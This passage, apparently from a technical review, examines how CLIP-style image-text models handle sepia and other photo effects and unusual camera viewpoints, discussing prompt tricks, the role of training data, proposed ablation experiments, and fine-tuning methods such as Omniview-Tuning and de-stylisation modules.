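The divisor is larger for classes whose plain prompt already points towards "sepia". In this invented example, the picture is a sepia photograph of a modern sports car, $v$ has length 0.5, and $x\cdot v$ is 0.10. The overlap $t_y\cdot v$ is 0.05 for "sports car" and 0.10 for "vintage car".

| Prompts | Sports car | Vintage car | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.262 | 0.264 | Vintage car |
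| With "sepia", before normalisation | 0.362 | 0.364 | Vintage car |
| With "sepia", after normalisation | 0.312 | 0.302 | Sports car |

Normalisation corrects the answer here because it removes some of the advantage that sepia gave to "vintage car". But the divisor depends only on the prompts, so the correction applies to every sepia picture. For example, a sepia picture of a real vintage car might score 0.262 for "vintage car" and 0.250 for "sports car" with the plain prompts. With the sepia prompts, these scores would become 0.3006 and 0.3012, and the model would wrongly choose "sports car".

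The second way is interaction. The text encoder processes the whole prompt, so "sepia" may change the embedding of "lemon" differently from that of "bicycle". Ideally, the lemon embedding would give less weight to yellow and more to shape, while the bicycle embedding would stay much the same. If $w_y$ is the part of the change that is specific to class $y$, it adds $x\cdot w_y$ to that class's score, and only this part could encode how a particular object looks in sepia.

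An experiment in *PerceptionCLIP* shows that a large rise in similarity can have little effect on the ranking. An and colleagues applied two changes at once to ImageNet pictures and added different kinds of text to the prompts. The "wrong" text described an unaltered picture, with words such as "upright", and the random text was a meaningless string of characters.

| Pictures | Text added | Similarity to the right class | Accuracy |
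|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped, colours inverted | None | 0.254 | 19.4% |
| | Random | 0.282 | 20.9% |
| | Wrong | 0.263 | 20.0% |
| | Correct | 0.303 | 21.3% |
| Greyscale, warped | None | 0.267 | 29.8% |
| | Random | 0.306 | 30.5% |
| | Wrong | 0.265 | 30.1% |
| | Correct | 0.322 | 30.6% |

For the greyscale pictures, adding the correct description to the prompt raises the similarity by 0.055, about the margin by which "a diagram" beats "a dog" in OpenAI's sample run. Accuracy rises by only 0.8 points, and a random string raises it by nearly as much. The description must therefore also raise the similarity for the wrong classes by most of the same amount.

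An and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the scores of the strongest wrong classes when the prompts correctly described a single change to the image. These scores rose, but the right class's score rose more for every change they tested, and its probability increased by 1.5 percentage points on average. The vector that the description adds is thus mostly the same for every class, with a small part that favours the right class.

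### Averaging many prompts

OpenAI's standard method uses 80 prompts per class instead of one, including "a bad photo of a dog", "a sculpture of a dog" and some that describe black-and-white pictures. It averages the 80 text embeddings for each class and scales the result to length 1. The averages can be computed in advance, so the extra prompts add no work for each picture.

The additive argument also applies to averaged templates. If each template $i$ adds a vector $v_i$ to every class, the average adds the mean of the $v_i$ to every class, and before normalisation this mean again cancels out of the ranking. Any improvement has to come from normalisation, from interaction between template and class, or from a steadier estimate of the class as the quirks of individual wordings average out. A black-and-white template also has the same small weight in the average whether or not the picture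 is in colour.

An and colleagues compared this method with their own, using a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 encoder:

| Prompts | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain prompt | 66.7% | 74.0% | 46.2% |
| 80 templates | 68.3% | 77.7% | 48.3% |
| *PerceptionCLIP*, colour scheme only | 66.9% | 74.5% | 47.0% |
| *PerceptionCLIP*, illumination only | 67.5% | 75.4% | 46.7% |
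| *PerceptionCLIP*, orientation only | 67.3% | 74.5% | 46.9% |
| *PerceptionCLIP*, condition only | 68.4% | 75.7% | 47.4% |
| *PerceptionCLIP*, best combination | 68.8% | 78.4% | 49.1% |
| Best combination, replaced by random strings | 67.6% | 75.5% | 47.6% |

The 80 templates add 1.6 points on ImageNet and 3.7 on ImageNet-R. The larger gain makes sense because some templates describe the kinds of art and toys that ImageNet-R contains, and a sculpture of a dog looks different from a real dog in ways that depend on the dog. But random strings account for a good part of the improvement on all three sets, so better accuracy doesn't prove that CLIP uses the words' meanings.

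Of the single attributes in this table, "condition" ("normal", "cool", "nice" or "weird") helps most on ImageNet, adding 1.7 points. The colour scheme, which distinguishes normal from black-and-white pictures, adds 0.2. Most ImageNet photographs are in colour, so this result is weak evidence of how much the colour attribute would help on a collection of black-and-white ones.

### Inferring the change before naming the object

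*PerceptionCLIP* aims to use the right description for each picture instead of the same mixture for all of them. It works in two steps:

1. CLIP estimates how likely each description $z$ is for the picture $x$, for example 80% for "black and white" and 20% for "normal".
2. For each description, CLIP computes the class probabilities with prompts that include it. The program then averages these probabilities, weighted by the results of the first step.

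In symbols,

$$
p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(y\mid x,z)\,\hat p(z\mid x)
$$

Suppose the black-and-white prompts give "husky" 60% and "wolf" 40%, while the normal prompts give them 45% and 55%. The final probability of "husky" is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 45% = 57%, so the method chooses "husky". If both sets of prompts gave the same class probabilities, the first step would not affect the result, however well CLIP recognised the editing. The method therefore depends on the same normalisation and interaction effects as a fixed sepia prompt.

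To see how much the right description can help, An and colleagues altered ImageNet pictures in 13 ways. These are the results for the changes closest to photographic effects and unusual orientations:

| Change | Plain prompt | Correct description | Wrong description | Random string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 59.5% | 60.0% | 59.5% | 59.7% |
| Brightening | 60.8% | 61.4% | 60.9% | 62.0% |
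| Blur | 38.9% | 39.9% | 39.2% | 39.7% |
| Solarising | 49.8% | 50.5% | 50.2% | 49.7% |
| Inverted colours | 35.3% | 36.7% | 35.9% | 36.1% |
| Rotated by 90° | 57.0% | 58.8% | 58.2% | 58.4% |
| Flipped top to bottom | 51.2% | 52.5% | 52.2% | 52.0% |

Averaged over all 13 changes, the correct description adds 1.2 points, while a wrong description or a random string adds 0.6. About half of the benefit therefore comes from adding any text. For brightened pictures, the random string helps more than the correct description. Descriptions that CLIP inferred itself worked as well as the correct ones on average, even though it identified the change only about 74% of the time in the two-way test. This is less surprising given that wrong descriptions also help a little.

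The greyscale row is also the closest available substitute for a zero-shot sepia result. The study doesn't name the encoder used in this experiment. If it was the ViT-B/16 from the main results, which classifies 66.7% of unaltered pictures correctly with a plain prompt, then removing the colour lowers CLIP's accuracy by about 7 points. The loss would be smaller for a weaker encoder, which would start from a lower accuracy. Describing the picture as black and white in the prompt recovers only half a point.

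Prompts help more with satellite pictures. On EuroSAT, which contains satellite images labelled by land use, accuracy rises from 51.4% with a plain prompt to 54.9% with "a centered satellite photo of", and to 59.2% with *PerceptionCLIP* and descriptions of the picture's source and condition. Replacing those descriptions with random strings gives 53.6%, so their meaning seems to matter here. Captions may explain the difference, as with the aerial views discussed earlier, since many describe landscapes seen from above but probably few describe a mug or a dog from that angle. In Ibrahim and colleagues' tests with varied poses, other prompts gave about the same results as the plain one.

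Conditioning on a description can also make errors worse. An and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds, a set of images of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, where CLIP tends to label the bird by its background. Adding "on land" and "on water" to the prompts raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 47% to 66% for a ViT-B/32 encoder, but lowered it from 27% to 16% for a ViT-B/16. Adding more detailed backgrounds, such as "in forest" and "on beach", raised the ViT-B/16's accuracy to 41%. An and colleagues also found that synonyms for the same attribute can give noticeably different results, so a prompt that works for one model and one set of pictures needs testing again on another.

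## How far training data explain the results

Changing the prompt usually recovers only one or two percentage points of accuracy on edited photographs, so most of a CLIP-style model's success or failure on them must come from what it learned in training. A model that scores well on sepia pictures may have learned to ignore tint, so that it would recognise a mug in any colour, or it may have seen so many sepia mugs in training that they are no longer unusual.

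These explanations overlap, because a model probably learns to ignore tints by being trained on many of them. But they make different predictions about pictures unlike those in the training data.

| Test pictures | If the model ignores the change | If the model depends on having seen such pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white (common) | Small drop, even without such pictures in training | Small drop, but a large one without such pictures in training |
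| Tilt-shift (rarer) | Small drop | Larger drop than for black and white |
| A car from directly above (rare combination) | Small drop | Large drop, even if cars and overhead views are each common |

A model could score highly on black-and-white photographs because its training data included many of them, or because it generalises from colour photographs. Comparing how much accuracy drops with different changes to the image doesn't show which explanation is right, because some changes remove more of the object than others. The best evidence therefore comes from experiments that change the training data.

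### Five possible causes of CLIP's robustness

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause of CLIP's high effective robustness (its accuracy on shifted pictures beyond the trend for ImageNet models). They considered five candidates:

| Possible cause | How they isolated it | Effect on robustness |
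|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Earlier studies that trained on random subsets | None |
| Captions in training | Same photographs, with captions or with class labels | None |
| Prompts | More than 100 variations, some with random words | None beyond that of lower accuracy |
| Contrastive loss | Contrastive training on ImageNet pictures without text | Little or none |
| Choice of training pictures | Web photographs instead of ImageNet, with hardly any use of language | Large |

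To test the effect of captions, researchers needed photographs with both labels and captions. Much of ImageNet comes from the photo site Flickr, so they retrieved the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one ResNet-50 on the photographs and this text, using CLIP's method, and another on the same photographs and their class labels. The caption-trained model reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and the label-trained one 48.7%. Both were about as robust as expected for their accuracy, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

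Fang and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, keeping the web photographs but removing most of the language. They started with an encoder trained on the images alone from YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million pictures whose text matched exactly one class, and trained the encoder on those labels. The resulting model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. The two models also had similar effective robustness.

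Some prompts seemed to raise robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses has the same effect, because random guesses are equally bad on ordinary and shifted pictures.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the choice of training pictures explains nearly all of CLIP's robustness, and that captions help mainly because they make varied pictures easy to collect. The evidence is strong for the comparisons they made, but the models they trained were much less accurate than OpenAI's. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still describes the source of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

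The study also tested only natural shifts, such as those in ObjectNet and drawings, and deliberately excluded synthetic ones such as blur. The training method may matter more for photo effects than for natural shifts. The encoder in the YFCC-15M experiment learned from images alone, which usually involves much heavier augmentation than CLIP's training. It might handle sepia better than a CLIP model trained on the same photographs, even though the two are about equally robust to natural shifts.

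### Training CLIP without drawings and paintings

The choice of training pictures could explain the results in two ways. Varied photographs might teach a model to recognise objects in any style, or the training set might already contain the styles used in the test. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, separated these possibilities for renditions, such as paintings, sketches and clip art.

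They worked with LAION-200M, a version of the LAION-400M web collection without near-duplicates. One of the researchers sorted 19,000 of its pictures into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases, mainly by texture. A picture with realistic fine texture counted as natural, and one with flat or simplified texture as a rendition. They then trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and applied them to the whole collection, with thresholds at which 98% of the pictures accepted for a category were correct in a validation test. This produced two training sets:

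- LAION-Natural, with about 57 million natural images;
- LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million renditions.

The strict thresholds left almost 64% of LAION-200M in neither set.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP models with a ViT-B/32 encoder from scratch, each on 57 million pictures. They removed test pictures that were in the wrong category, then tested the models on ImageNet, related datasets and DomainNet, which contains photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches.

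| Training pictures | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural, with 13 million pictures replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural, with 16 million pictures replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random pictures from LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained no renditions. The relative loss was about the same for smaller training sets, so it doesn't seem to disappear as the amount of data grows. CLIP's good results on drawings therefore depend heavily on having drawings in its training data. But the remaining 17.8% accuracy is far better than random guessing, so some of what the model learned from photographs carried over.

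Models trained only on LAION-Rendition needed far fewer pictures than models trained on photographs to reach the same accuracy on renditions, but did worse on photographs. Training on either kind of picture also helped a little with the other. For example, a model already trained on many photographs needed fewer renditions to do well on renditions.

In an earlier experiment, some of the same researchers removed the training pictures most similar to the test pictures, and CLIP still did well on drawings. This seemed to suggest that its success did not depend on similar training pictures. But the new classifiers showed that at least 6.4% of the remaining training pictures were renditions. Removing near-copies of a test picture is therefore not enough to rule out the influence of training data if thousands of other pictures share its style.

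### Where edited photographs fall

These results don't show that CLIP needs to see sepia photographs to recognise them, because LAION-Natural probably contains many. In their labelling rules, Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted retro, blurry, grainy and digitally altered pictures as natural if they kept their texture.

| Photograph | Likely category under these rules |
|---|---|
| Sepia portrait with visible skin and fabric | Natural |
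| Moderate HDR landscape | Natural |
| Tilt-shift street with a sharp subject | Natural |
| Photograph blurred until little texture remains | Ambiguous |
| Photograph turned into flat areas of colour | Rendition |

The classifiers may still have removed many edited photographs. At the strict threshold, they accepted only 36% of ImageNet's training pictures as natural, and they may have rejected unusual photographs more often. Without a count of the sepia pictures that passed, we can't tell whether LAION-Natural contains any.

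The same method can be applied to photo effects, but the size of the loss would probably differ, because sepia removes only colour, while a line drawing also removes texture and shading. The Instagram experiment is a closer comparison. It showed that exposure to filters can help a ResNet-50, but it did not measure how well CLIP would do without such exposure.

Removing the renditions from the training data hardly affected CLIP's robustness on natural test sets, including ObjectNet, which shows objects from varied viewpoints. CLIP's robustness on these sets therefore seems to come from training on photographs rather than art.

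### Combinations missing from the training data

A model doesn't need a picture of every object from every angle if it can combine what it has learned about each. Abbasi, Samiei and colleagues (2024), in *Language Plays a Pivotal Role in the Object-Attribute Compositional Generalization of CLIP*, tested this ability with unusual pairs of adjectives and objects, such as "hairy jeep" and "melting cardigan":

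1. They paired 30 adjectives with the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which gave 30,000 combinations.
2. They searched for the combinations in CLIP training data and discarded any that they found.
3. They generated pictures of the rest with a text-to-image model.
4. People removed the pictures that didn't match their descriptions.

The resulting test, ImageNet-AO, has about 50,000 pictures of 12,000 combinations. CLIP models trained on large collections, such as LAION and OpenAI's private data, chose the right combination far more often than models trained on the much smaller CC12M and YFCC-15M.

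The CC12M model beat the YFCC-15M model despite having less training data, so size wasn't the only factor. Abbasi and colleagues therefore measured how closely adjectives and objects were linked in the captions. The link is strong if the adjective makes the object easy to guess, as "melting" would if it only ever described ice cream. LAION-400M had the weakest link and the best results, followed by CC12M and then YFCC-15M. With so few training sets, though, other differences between them could explain the pattern.

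Abbasi and colleagues also credit the use of language in training, because CLIP models beat ImageNet classifiers at naming the object in these pictures. But the CLIP models were trained on different pictures, and far more of them. When Fang's group trained both kinds of model on the same photographs, captions did not improve robustness, although that study didn't test new combinations.

ImageNet-AO's combinations of adjectives and objects may also not be new to every model. OpenAI hasn't released its training data, and a caption search would miss a picture of a hairy jeep captioned only "my new car". ImageNet-AO's pictures are all computer-generated, and its adjectives describe objects, not camera angles or photo effects.

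### More pictures or more kinds of picture?

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) used simple pictures, such as coloured digits and rendered shapes, to control exactly which combinations of properties the model saw in training. Two properties each take $n$ values, and the model sees each value in $k$ combinations. With ten colours, ten shapes and $k=2$, for example, it trains on 20 of the 100 combinations and has to recognise the colour and shape in the other 80.

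When each property had three values and each value appeared in only one training combination, ResNet-50 models trained from scratch were almost perfect on combinations they had seen, but typically lost 60% to 80% of that accuracy on new ones. Adding new combinations to the training data closed the gap, but using four times as many pictures of the same combinations did not. Accuracy on unseen combinations was near random guessing when the training data covered less than about a tenth of all combinations, and above 90% on most of the datasets when it covered more than three-quarters.

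The models that coped best with new combinations had embeddings that were close to a sum of two parts, one for each property. If embeddings worked this way for objects and viewpoints, a model could find the embedding $x$ of a car seen from above without having seen one:

$$
x_{\text{car, above}} = x_{\text{car, side}} + x_{\text{mug, above}} - x_{\text{mug, side}}
$$

Uselis and colleagues prove that if a model represents an image exactly as a sum of parts, one for each property, and those parts are sufficiently independent, two combinations per property value are enough to learn a classifier that correctly identifies all the others. Large pretrained models only partly meet these conditions. When the researchers applied the two-combination method to CLIP and DINOv2, accuracy on new combinations was over 90% for some properties but much lower for others. CLIP was strongest on colour, and DINOv2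 on shape, size and orientation.

This fits the pattern in earlier sections, where CLIP handled changes of colour much better than changes of pose. A sum also describes sepia better than it describes an overhead view. Sepia changes every photograph in much the same way, whereas moving the camera overhead turns a mug into a circle and a car into a rounded rectangle. A model may therefore apply what it learned from sepia portraits to a sepia bicycle, but it may need overhead pictures of many more kinds of object. This is an inference from simple pictures, and nobody seems to have tested it on photographs.

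### Do web photographs cover enough viewpoints?

CLIP may struggle with unusual viewpoints because people rarely photograph objects from them. The results so far support this only indirectly. MetaCLIP scores much higher than OpenAI's CLIP on ImageNet-V+ with the same encoder design, which suggests that training data matter. But in the COVAR test, recent encoders trained on far more pictures lost about as much accuracy from a new viewpoint as older ones. If the test pictures didn't cause this, the additional training pictures may mostly show objects from the usual angles.

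To check the explanation, someone would have to measure which angles the training pictures cover for each kind of object. A program could estimate the azimuth and elevation of every car in the collection and sort the pictures into a grid. With a set $V$ of grid cells and $n_{y,v}$ pictures of class $y$ in cell $v$, the coverage of the class is

$$
C_y=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\big[n_{y,v}\ge m\big]
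$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the cell contains at least $m$ pictures. In an invented example, the grid has 12 azimuths and 6 bands of elevation. A million photographs of cars, all taken from between level and 30° above, would fill at most 12 of the 72 cells, or 17%. Five thousand photographs spread evenly would fill them all if $m$ were 50.

If lack of coverage causes the errors, CLIP should do worst on the viewing angles that are rarest in its training data, even after allowing for how much of the object each angle hides. The program that estimates those angles could share CLIP's weakness and misjudge unusual views, so people would need to check a sample of its estimates. There appears to be no published measurement of this kind for LAION or DataComp, two large web collections.

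Uselis and colleagues come closest to explaining the results from training data, with a table of which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M captions. Most of its cells are empty, which means that many plausible combinations are missing from the text. Captions give little information about viewpoint, though, because few people write "mug seen from 60° above".

### Counting objects and counting effects

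In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets, mostly names of objects and scenes, appear in several training collections. They searched the captions for each concept, used an image-tagging model to find it in the pictures, and counted the cases where both methods agreed.

CLIP's accuracy on a concept rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency $f$:

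$$
A(f)\approx a+b\log_{10}f
$$

If $b$ were 10 points, going from 1,000 to 10,000 pictures would add 10 points, and the next 10 would take 90,000 more pictures. The trend persisted after the researchers removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the test sets. Rare concepts may also be harder to tell apart, so frequency may not explain the whole trend.

The formula doesn't directly predict accuracy on photo effects, because it concerns how often the object to be named appears in the training data. A sepia filter changes the colours in a photograph of a dog, but the correct label is still "dog". The frequency of sepia photographs could therefore matter much less than the frequency of dogs, or matter only for objects that people recognise by their colour.

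Published counts of photo effects are also too coarse to test the idea:

- Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, used an AI model to sort 1.5 million pictures by style. One of the 15 styles is "monochrome photography", which combines black-and-white, greyscale and sepia. The pictures come from a collection filtered for size and attractiveness, so its proportions may differ from those in CLIP's training data.
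- *From Pixels to Prose* (2024) classifies 85.9% of a large captioned collection as photographs, without dividing them by effect.
- *Discovering beautiful attributes for aesthetic image analysis* (2014) lists 1,301 duotone pictures, 845 long exposures and 396 HDR pictures in a collection from online photography contests. These numbers depend on the themes of the contests.

We found no count of how often words such as "sepia", "tilt-shift" or "top view" appear in LAION or DataComp. Such a count would be easy to make but hard to interpret. It would miss the many sepia portraits whose captions give only the person's name, and it could include unrelated images, because "HDR" also appears in advertisements for televisions and *Sepia* is a genus of cuttlefish. Even tags that photographers choose themselves can mislead, and *Recognizing Image Style* (2013) calls those on Flickr quite unreliable.

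It would be better to look for these effects in the pixels. A simple program could find most greyscale and standard sepia pictures because their colour values have nearly fixed proportions. Finding HDR and tilt-shift pictures would require a trained classifier. CLIP may be a poor choice for this, since Aubin and colleagues found that its embeddings mixed up what a picture shows with how it was made.

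### The missing experiment

Counting how often each effect appears in the training data could show that CLIP does better on common effects, but not that their frequency is the reason. To establish the cause, researchers would have to remove one effect from the training data, retrain the model and test it on paired pictures. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind for sepia, HDR or tilt-shift.

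For sepia, it could work as follows:

1. Find the sepia pictures in a training collection and remove them.
2. Make a control collection by removing the same number of colour pictures with similar subjects. Otherwise, removing sepia might also remove many of the portraits and old buildings.
3. Train the same model on each collection several times, because results vary by chance.
4. Test every model on ordinary photographs and on sepia copies of them.

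If $D$ is the drop in accuracy from the ordinary photographs to their sepia copies, the effect of exposure is

$$
E=D_{\text{without sepia}}-D_{\text{control}}
$$

A third collection should leave out all black-and-white pictures as well, because they are so similar to sepia. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Removed from training | Ordinary photographs | Sepia copies | Drop | $E$ |
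|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar colour pictures (control) | 60% | 56% | 4 points | – |
| Sepia | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 1 point |
| Sepia and black and white | 60% | 44% | 16 points | 12 points |

In this example, recognising sepia photographs depends very little on having sepia pictures in the training data, but it does depend on having monochrome pictures of some kind. If $E$ stayed near zero in the last row too, the model would have learned to ignore the loss of colour without training on examples of it.

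The removal of sepia pictures has to be thorough. If 1% of 57 million pictures are sepia and a program finds 95% of them, 28,500 remain, one-twentieth of the original number. If accuracy on sepia followed a logarithmic trend like the one for objects, a model trained on the remaining pictures could keep much of the benefit, and the experiment would underestimate the effect of exposure. The program should therefore remove doubtful cases, even if some are colour photographs.

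Researchers could also start with a training collection free of sepia and apply the effect to a share of the photographs, such as 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Toning only the animals and then testing on sepia vehicles would show whether what the model learns about sepia from one subject carries over to another. Comparing a version with unchanged captions to one with "sepia" added would show whether naming the effect makes a difference.

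The effect of training data is harder to test for viewpoint, because a filter can't turn an ordinary photograph into an overhead one. Researchers would have to find the overhead photographs of some classes, such as cars and chairs, and remove them from the training data while keeping those of other classes. They could then train a model on the remaining data and test it on renderings or staged photographs of the same objects from overhead and ordinary angles. If accuracy from above fell only for the classes without overhead pictures, that would mean the model needs to see each kind of object from that angle. If it barely fell, that would mean the model can combine a familiar object with an angle it learned from other objects.

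Testing whether training on unusual viewpoints and photo effects affects how well models recognise them would take a manageable amount of computing. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained each of their models within several days on a single machine with four or eight graphics processors, and the relative loss on renditions was stable between their smaller and larger training sets. A small model might therefore be enough, though someone would still have to check that the results for viewpoints and photo effects also hold at larger scales.

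## Ways to make the models less sensitive

Choosing better training data only helps people who can afford to train a model from scratch. Cheaper options are to train an existing model a little further, correct its internal features, or adjust the camera to take a better photograph. Researchers have mostly tried further training for unusual viewpoints, feature correction for photo filters, and camera control for exposure.

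### Training on many views of the same object

Ruan and colleagues introduced Omniview-Tuning, which makes an already trained CLIP-style model less sensitive to viewpoint. The method needs captioned pictures of the same object from many sides. These are scarce on the web, so the researchers built MVCap, a collection of 4.6 million image-caption pairs showing about 95,000 objects in 1,600 categories. Of these objects, 24,495 are 3D models, each rendered from 100 random positions level with the object or above it. The rest are real objects filmed on video, with about 30 frames each, so slightly more than half of the pictures are renderings.

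InstructBLIP, a model that describes pictures, generated the captions. Such models also have trouble with unusual viewpoints, and InstructBLIP described some views of a couch as a bed. The researchers therefore put the correct category in its instructions and asked for a short description that mentioned it. This keeps the category the same across views of an object, though the rest of the caption can vary.

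Captions connect two views of an object only indirectly. Omniview-Tuning also compares the pictures with each other, but an object with 100 views has 4,950 pairs of them, so it takes a shortcut:

1. It computes the embedding of every view.
2. It averages the embeddings into an "anchor" for the object.
3. It finds the five views whose embeddings are furthest from the anchor.
4. It trains the encoder to bring those five closer to the anchor, while still matching pictures with captions.

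The average in step 2 is weighted. A view's weight is 1 divided by the sum of its distances to its five nearest neighbours, so a sum of 0.1 gives a weight of 10 and a sum of 0.5 gives a weight of 2. This keeps the anchor close to the typical views. The full loss is

$$
L=L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\in O_i}\max\big(d(x_{ij},c_i)+m,\,0\big)
$$

where $L_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the usual contrastive loss, $x_{ij}$ is the embedding of view $j$ of object $i$, $c_i$ is the object's anchor, $O_i$ is the set of its five most deviant views, and $d$ is the cosine distance. The margin $m$ shifts the point at which the penalty starts, and $\lambda$, which Ruan and colleagues set to 1, determines how much the second term counts. The program repeats the search before each pass through the data, because the embeddings change during training.

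Training changes only a LoRA adapter in the image encoder and a small added module that transforms the encoder's embedding. The final embedding gives the module's output a weight of 10% and the encoder's 90%. The adapter and module together have 6.6 million parameters in a ViT-B model of about 150 million, and 11.8 million in a ViT-L/14 model of 428 million. One training pass on a single GPU takes about 12 hours for the smaller encoders and 60 hours for the large one. An earlier method, which used 3D reconstruction to find difficult viewpoints, needed about 400 hours to train a ResNet-50 on only 1,000 objects.

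These are the average accuracies of three OpenCLIP models before and after tuning:

| Encoder | Four viewpoint tests | Five other shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 42.8% → 52.4% | 52.2% → 49.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46.4% → 56.6% | 53.6% → 52.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | 53.4% → 62.3% | 56.8% → 57.3% |

Accuracy on the viewpoint tests rises by 9.6, 10.2 and 8.9 points for the three models. Ruan and colleagues report losses of 2.6, 1.4 and 0.2 points on the other sets, but their averages show losses of 2.5 and 0.7 points for the two smaller models and a gain of 0.5 points for the large one.

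Losses on some datasets are much larger than these averages. The ViT-B/32 model loses 10.7 points on ImageNet-R and 7.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, partly offset by a gain of 8.0 on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs chosen to mislead classifiers. It also loses 10.8 points on CIFAR-100, a set of very small pictures. Tuning on renderings and video frames seems to have made the model worse at recognising art and tiny pictures. The large model loses less, 3.2 points on ImageNet-R and 4.5 on CIFAR-100.

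The researchers also mixed ImageNet's training pictures into the tuning data, which could raise accuracy on any test that uses ImageNet classes. Training ViT-L/14 on the same pictures with only the contrastive loss raised its viewpoint accuracy by 2.6 points, which shows how much the data alone contributed. The gain was 4.1 points with the added module, and 8.9 with both the module and the alignment loss. More than half of the improvement therefore came from aligning the views. The search for deviant views mattered less, since ViT-B/32's viewpoint accuracy was only about a point lower when it used randomly chosen views.

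### Do rendered training objects favour rendered tests?

Since more than half of MVCap consists of renderings, the tuned models may have become better at recognising rendered objects in general. Their gains are indeed much larger on ImageNet-V+, which is synthetic, than on the real photographs of unusual poses in OOD-CV:

| Model | Gain on ImageNet-V+ | Gain on OOD-CV, pose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 22.4 points | 5.9 points |
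| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/16 | 17.5 points | 8.4 points |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-L/14 | 16.6 points | 4.9 points |
| MetaCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 13.8 points | 6.2 points |
| MetaCLIP, ViT-B/16 | 15.2 points | 6.3 points |
| MetaCLIP, ViT-L/14 | 9.0 points | −1.9 points |

For the smallest OpenCLIP model, ImageNet-V+ accounts for more than half of the average gain on the four viewpoint tests. Some of MVCap's 3D models come from IM3D, a collection introduced in the same earlier paper as ImageNet-V+, so the training and test pictures may share a rendering style or even some objects.

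But the real photographs also left less room for improvement. Before tuning, the smallest OpenCLIP model scored 46.9% on OOD-CV's unusual poses, and its comparison score was 53.5%. After tuning, it scored 52.8% on the unusual poses, and its comparison score was 51.7%. The gap had closed, so this test couldn't have shown a much larger improvement in robustness to viewpoint.

LLaVA-1.5 shows the same pattern when it describes pictures using the tuned version of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 encoder. The share of descriptions with the right category rises from 20.4% to 26.4% on ImageNet-V+, but only from 46.4% to 46.5% on OOD-CV's unusual poses. Before tuning, LLaVA already did slightly better on those poses than on OOD-CV's ordinary photographs, so again there was no drop in accuracy for tuning to reverse.

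The tests so far can't separate the two explanations. Researchers could separate them by tuning one model on MVCap's renderings and another on its video frames, then testing both on staged photographs from difficult angles. If the model tuned on renderings gained much less on these photographs than the model tuned on video frames, its gain on ImageNet-V+ would be mostly due to familiarity with the style of rendered images.

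### Undoing a filter inside the network

The de-stylisation module of Wu and colleagues tries to reverse the changes that filters such as Toaster make to a network's feature channels.

The method uses instance normalisation, which rescales each channel separately for each picture. If a channel has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in a picture, each value $x$ becomes

$$
y=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta
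$$

Style-transfer programs set the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ to make a photograph look like a painting. Wu and colleagues use the same operation to remove a style. A fixed network extracts features from the filtered picture, and five trained layers predict a scale and a shift for each channel from those features. Because the prediction depends on the picture, the method can correct the Toaster filter differently from the Gotham filter.

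Suppose a filter changes a channel's mean from 0.40 to 0.65 and its standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.10. A value of 0.60 becomes 0.75, which is still one standard deviation above the channel's mean. If the module predicts a scale of 0.20 and a shift of 0.40, it recovers the original value: 0.20 × (0.75 − 0.65)/0.10 + 0.40 = 0.60. The recovery is exact only if the filter scaled and shifted the whole channel evenly. The module can't use a scale and shift to separate values that the filter made equal.

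Most networks have no instance normalisation layers, and adding them can disrupt features that already work well. A general version of the module therefore adds its output to the existing features instead of replacing them. In a simpler variant without this shortcut, ResNet-50's accuracy on filtered pictures fell to 36.2%.

Wu and colleagues trained the general version on a tenth of ImageNet's training pictures, each with one random filter, and left the rest of the network unchanged. They compared it with other ways of handling the 20 filters:

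| Method | Accuracy on filtered pictures |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 without correction | 67.2% |
| Recomputing the normalisation statistics for each filter | 68.9% |
| Removing the filter with an image generator first | 35.5% |
| De-stylisation module | 71.4% |
| Retraining the whole network on the same small set | 72.5% |

The image generator probably did badly because it added faults of its own. Retraining the whole network works best here, but only because the training pictures cover every class in the test. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained on half of the classes and tested on the other half. Retraining lowered accuracy on the new classes from 67.6% to 60.0%, while the module raised it to 71.4%. This result is more relevant to zero-shot classification, because a user may ask for classes that were not in any filtered training set.

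The experiment shows that the correction works on new objects, but it used the same 20 filters in training and testing, so it doesn't show whether the correction works on other filters. A sepia preset from another app, for example, might need its own training pictures.

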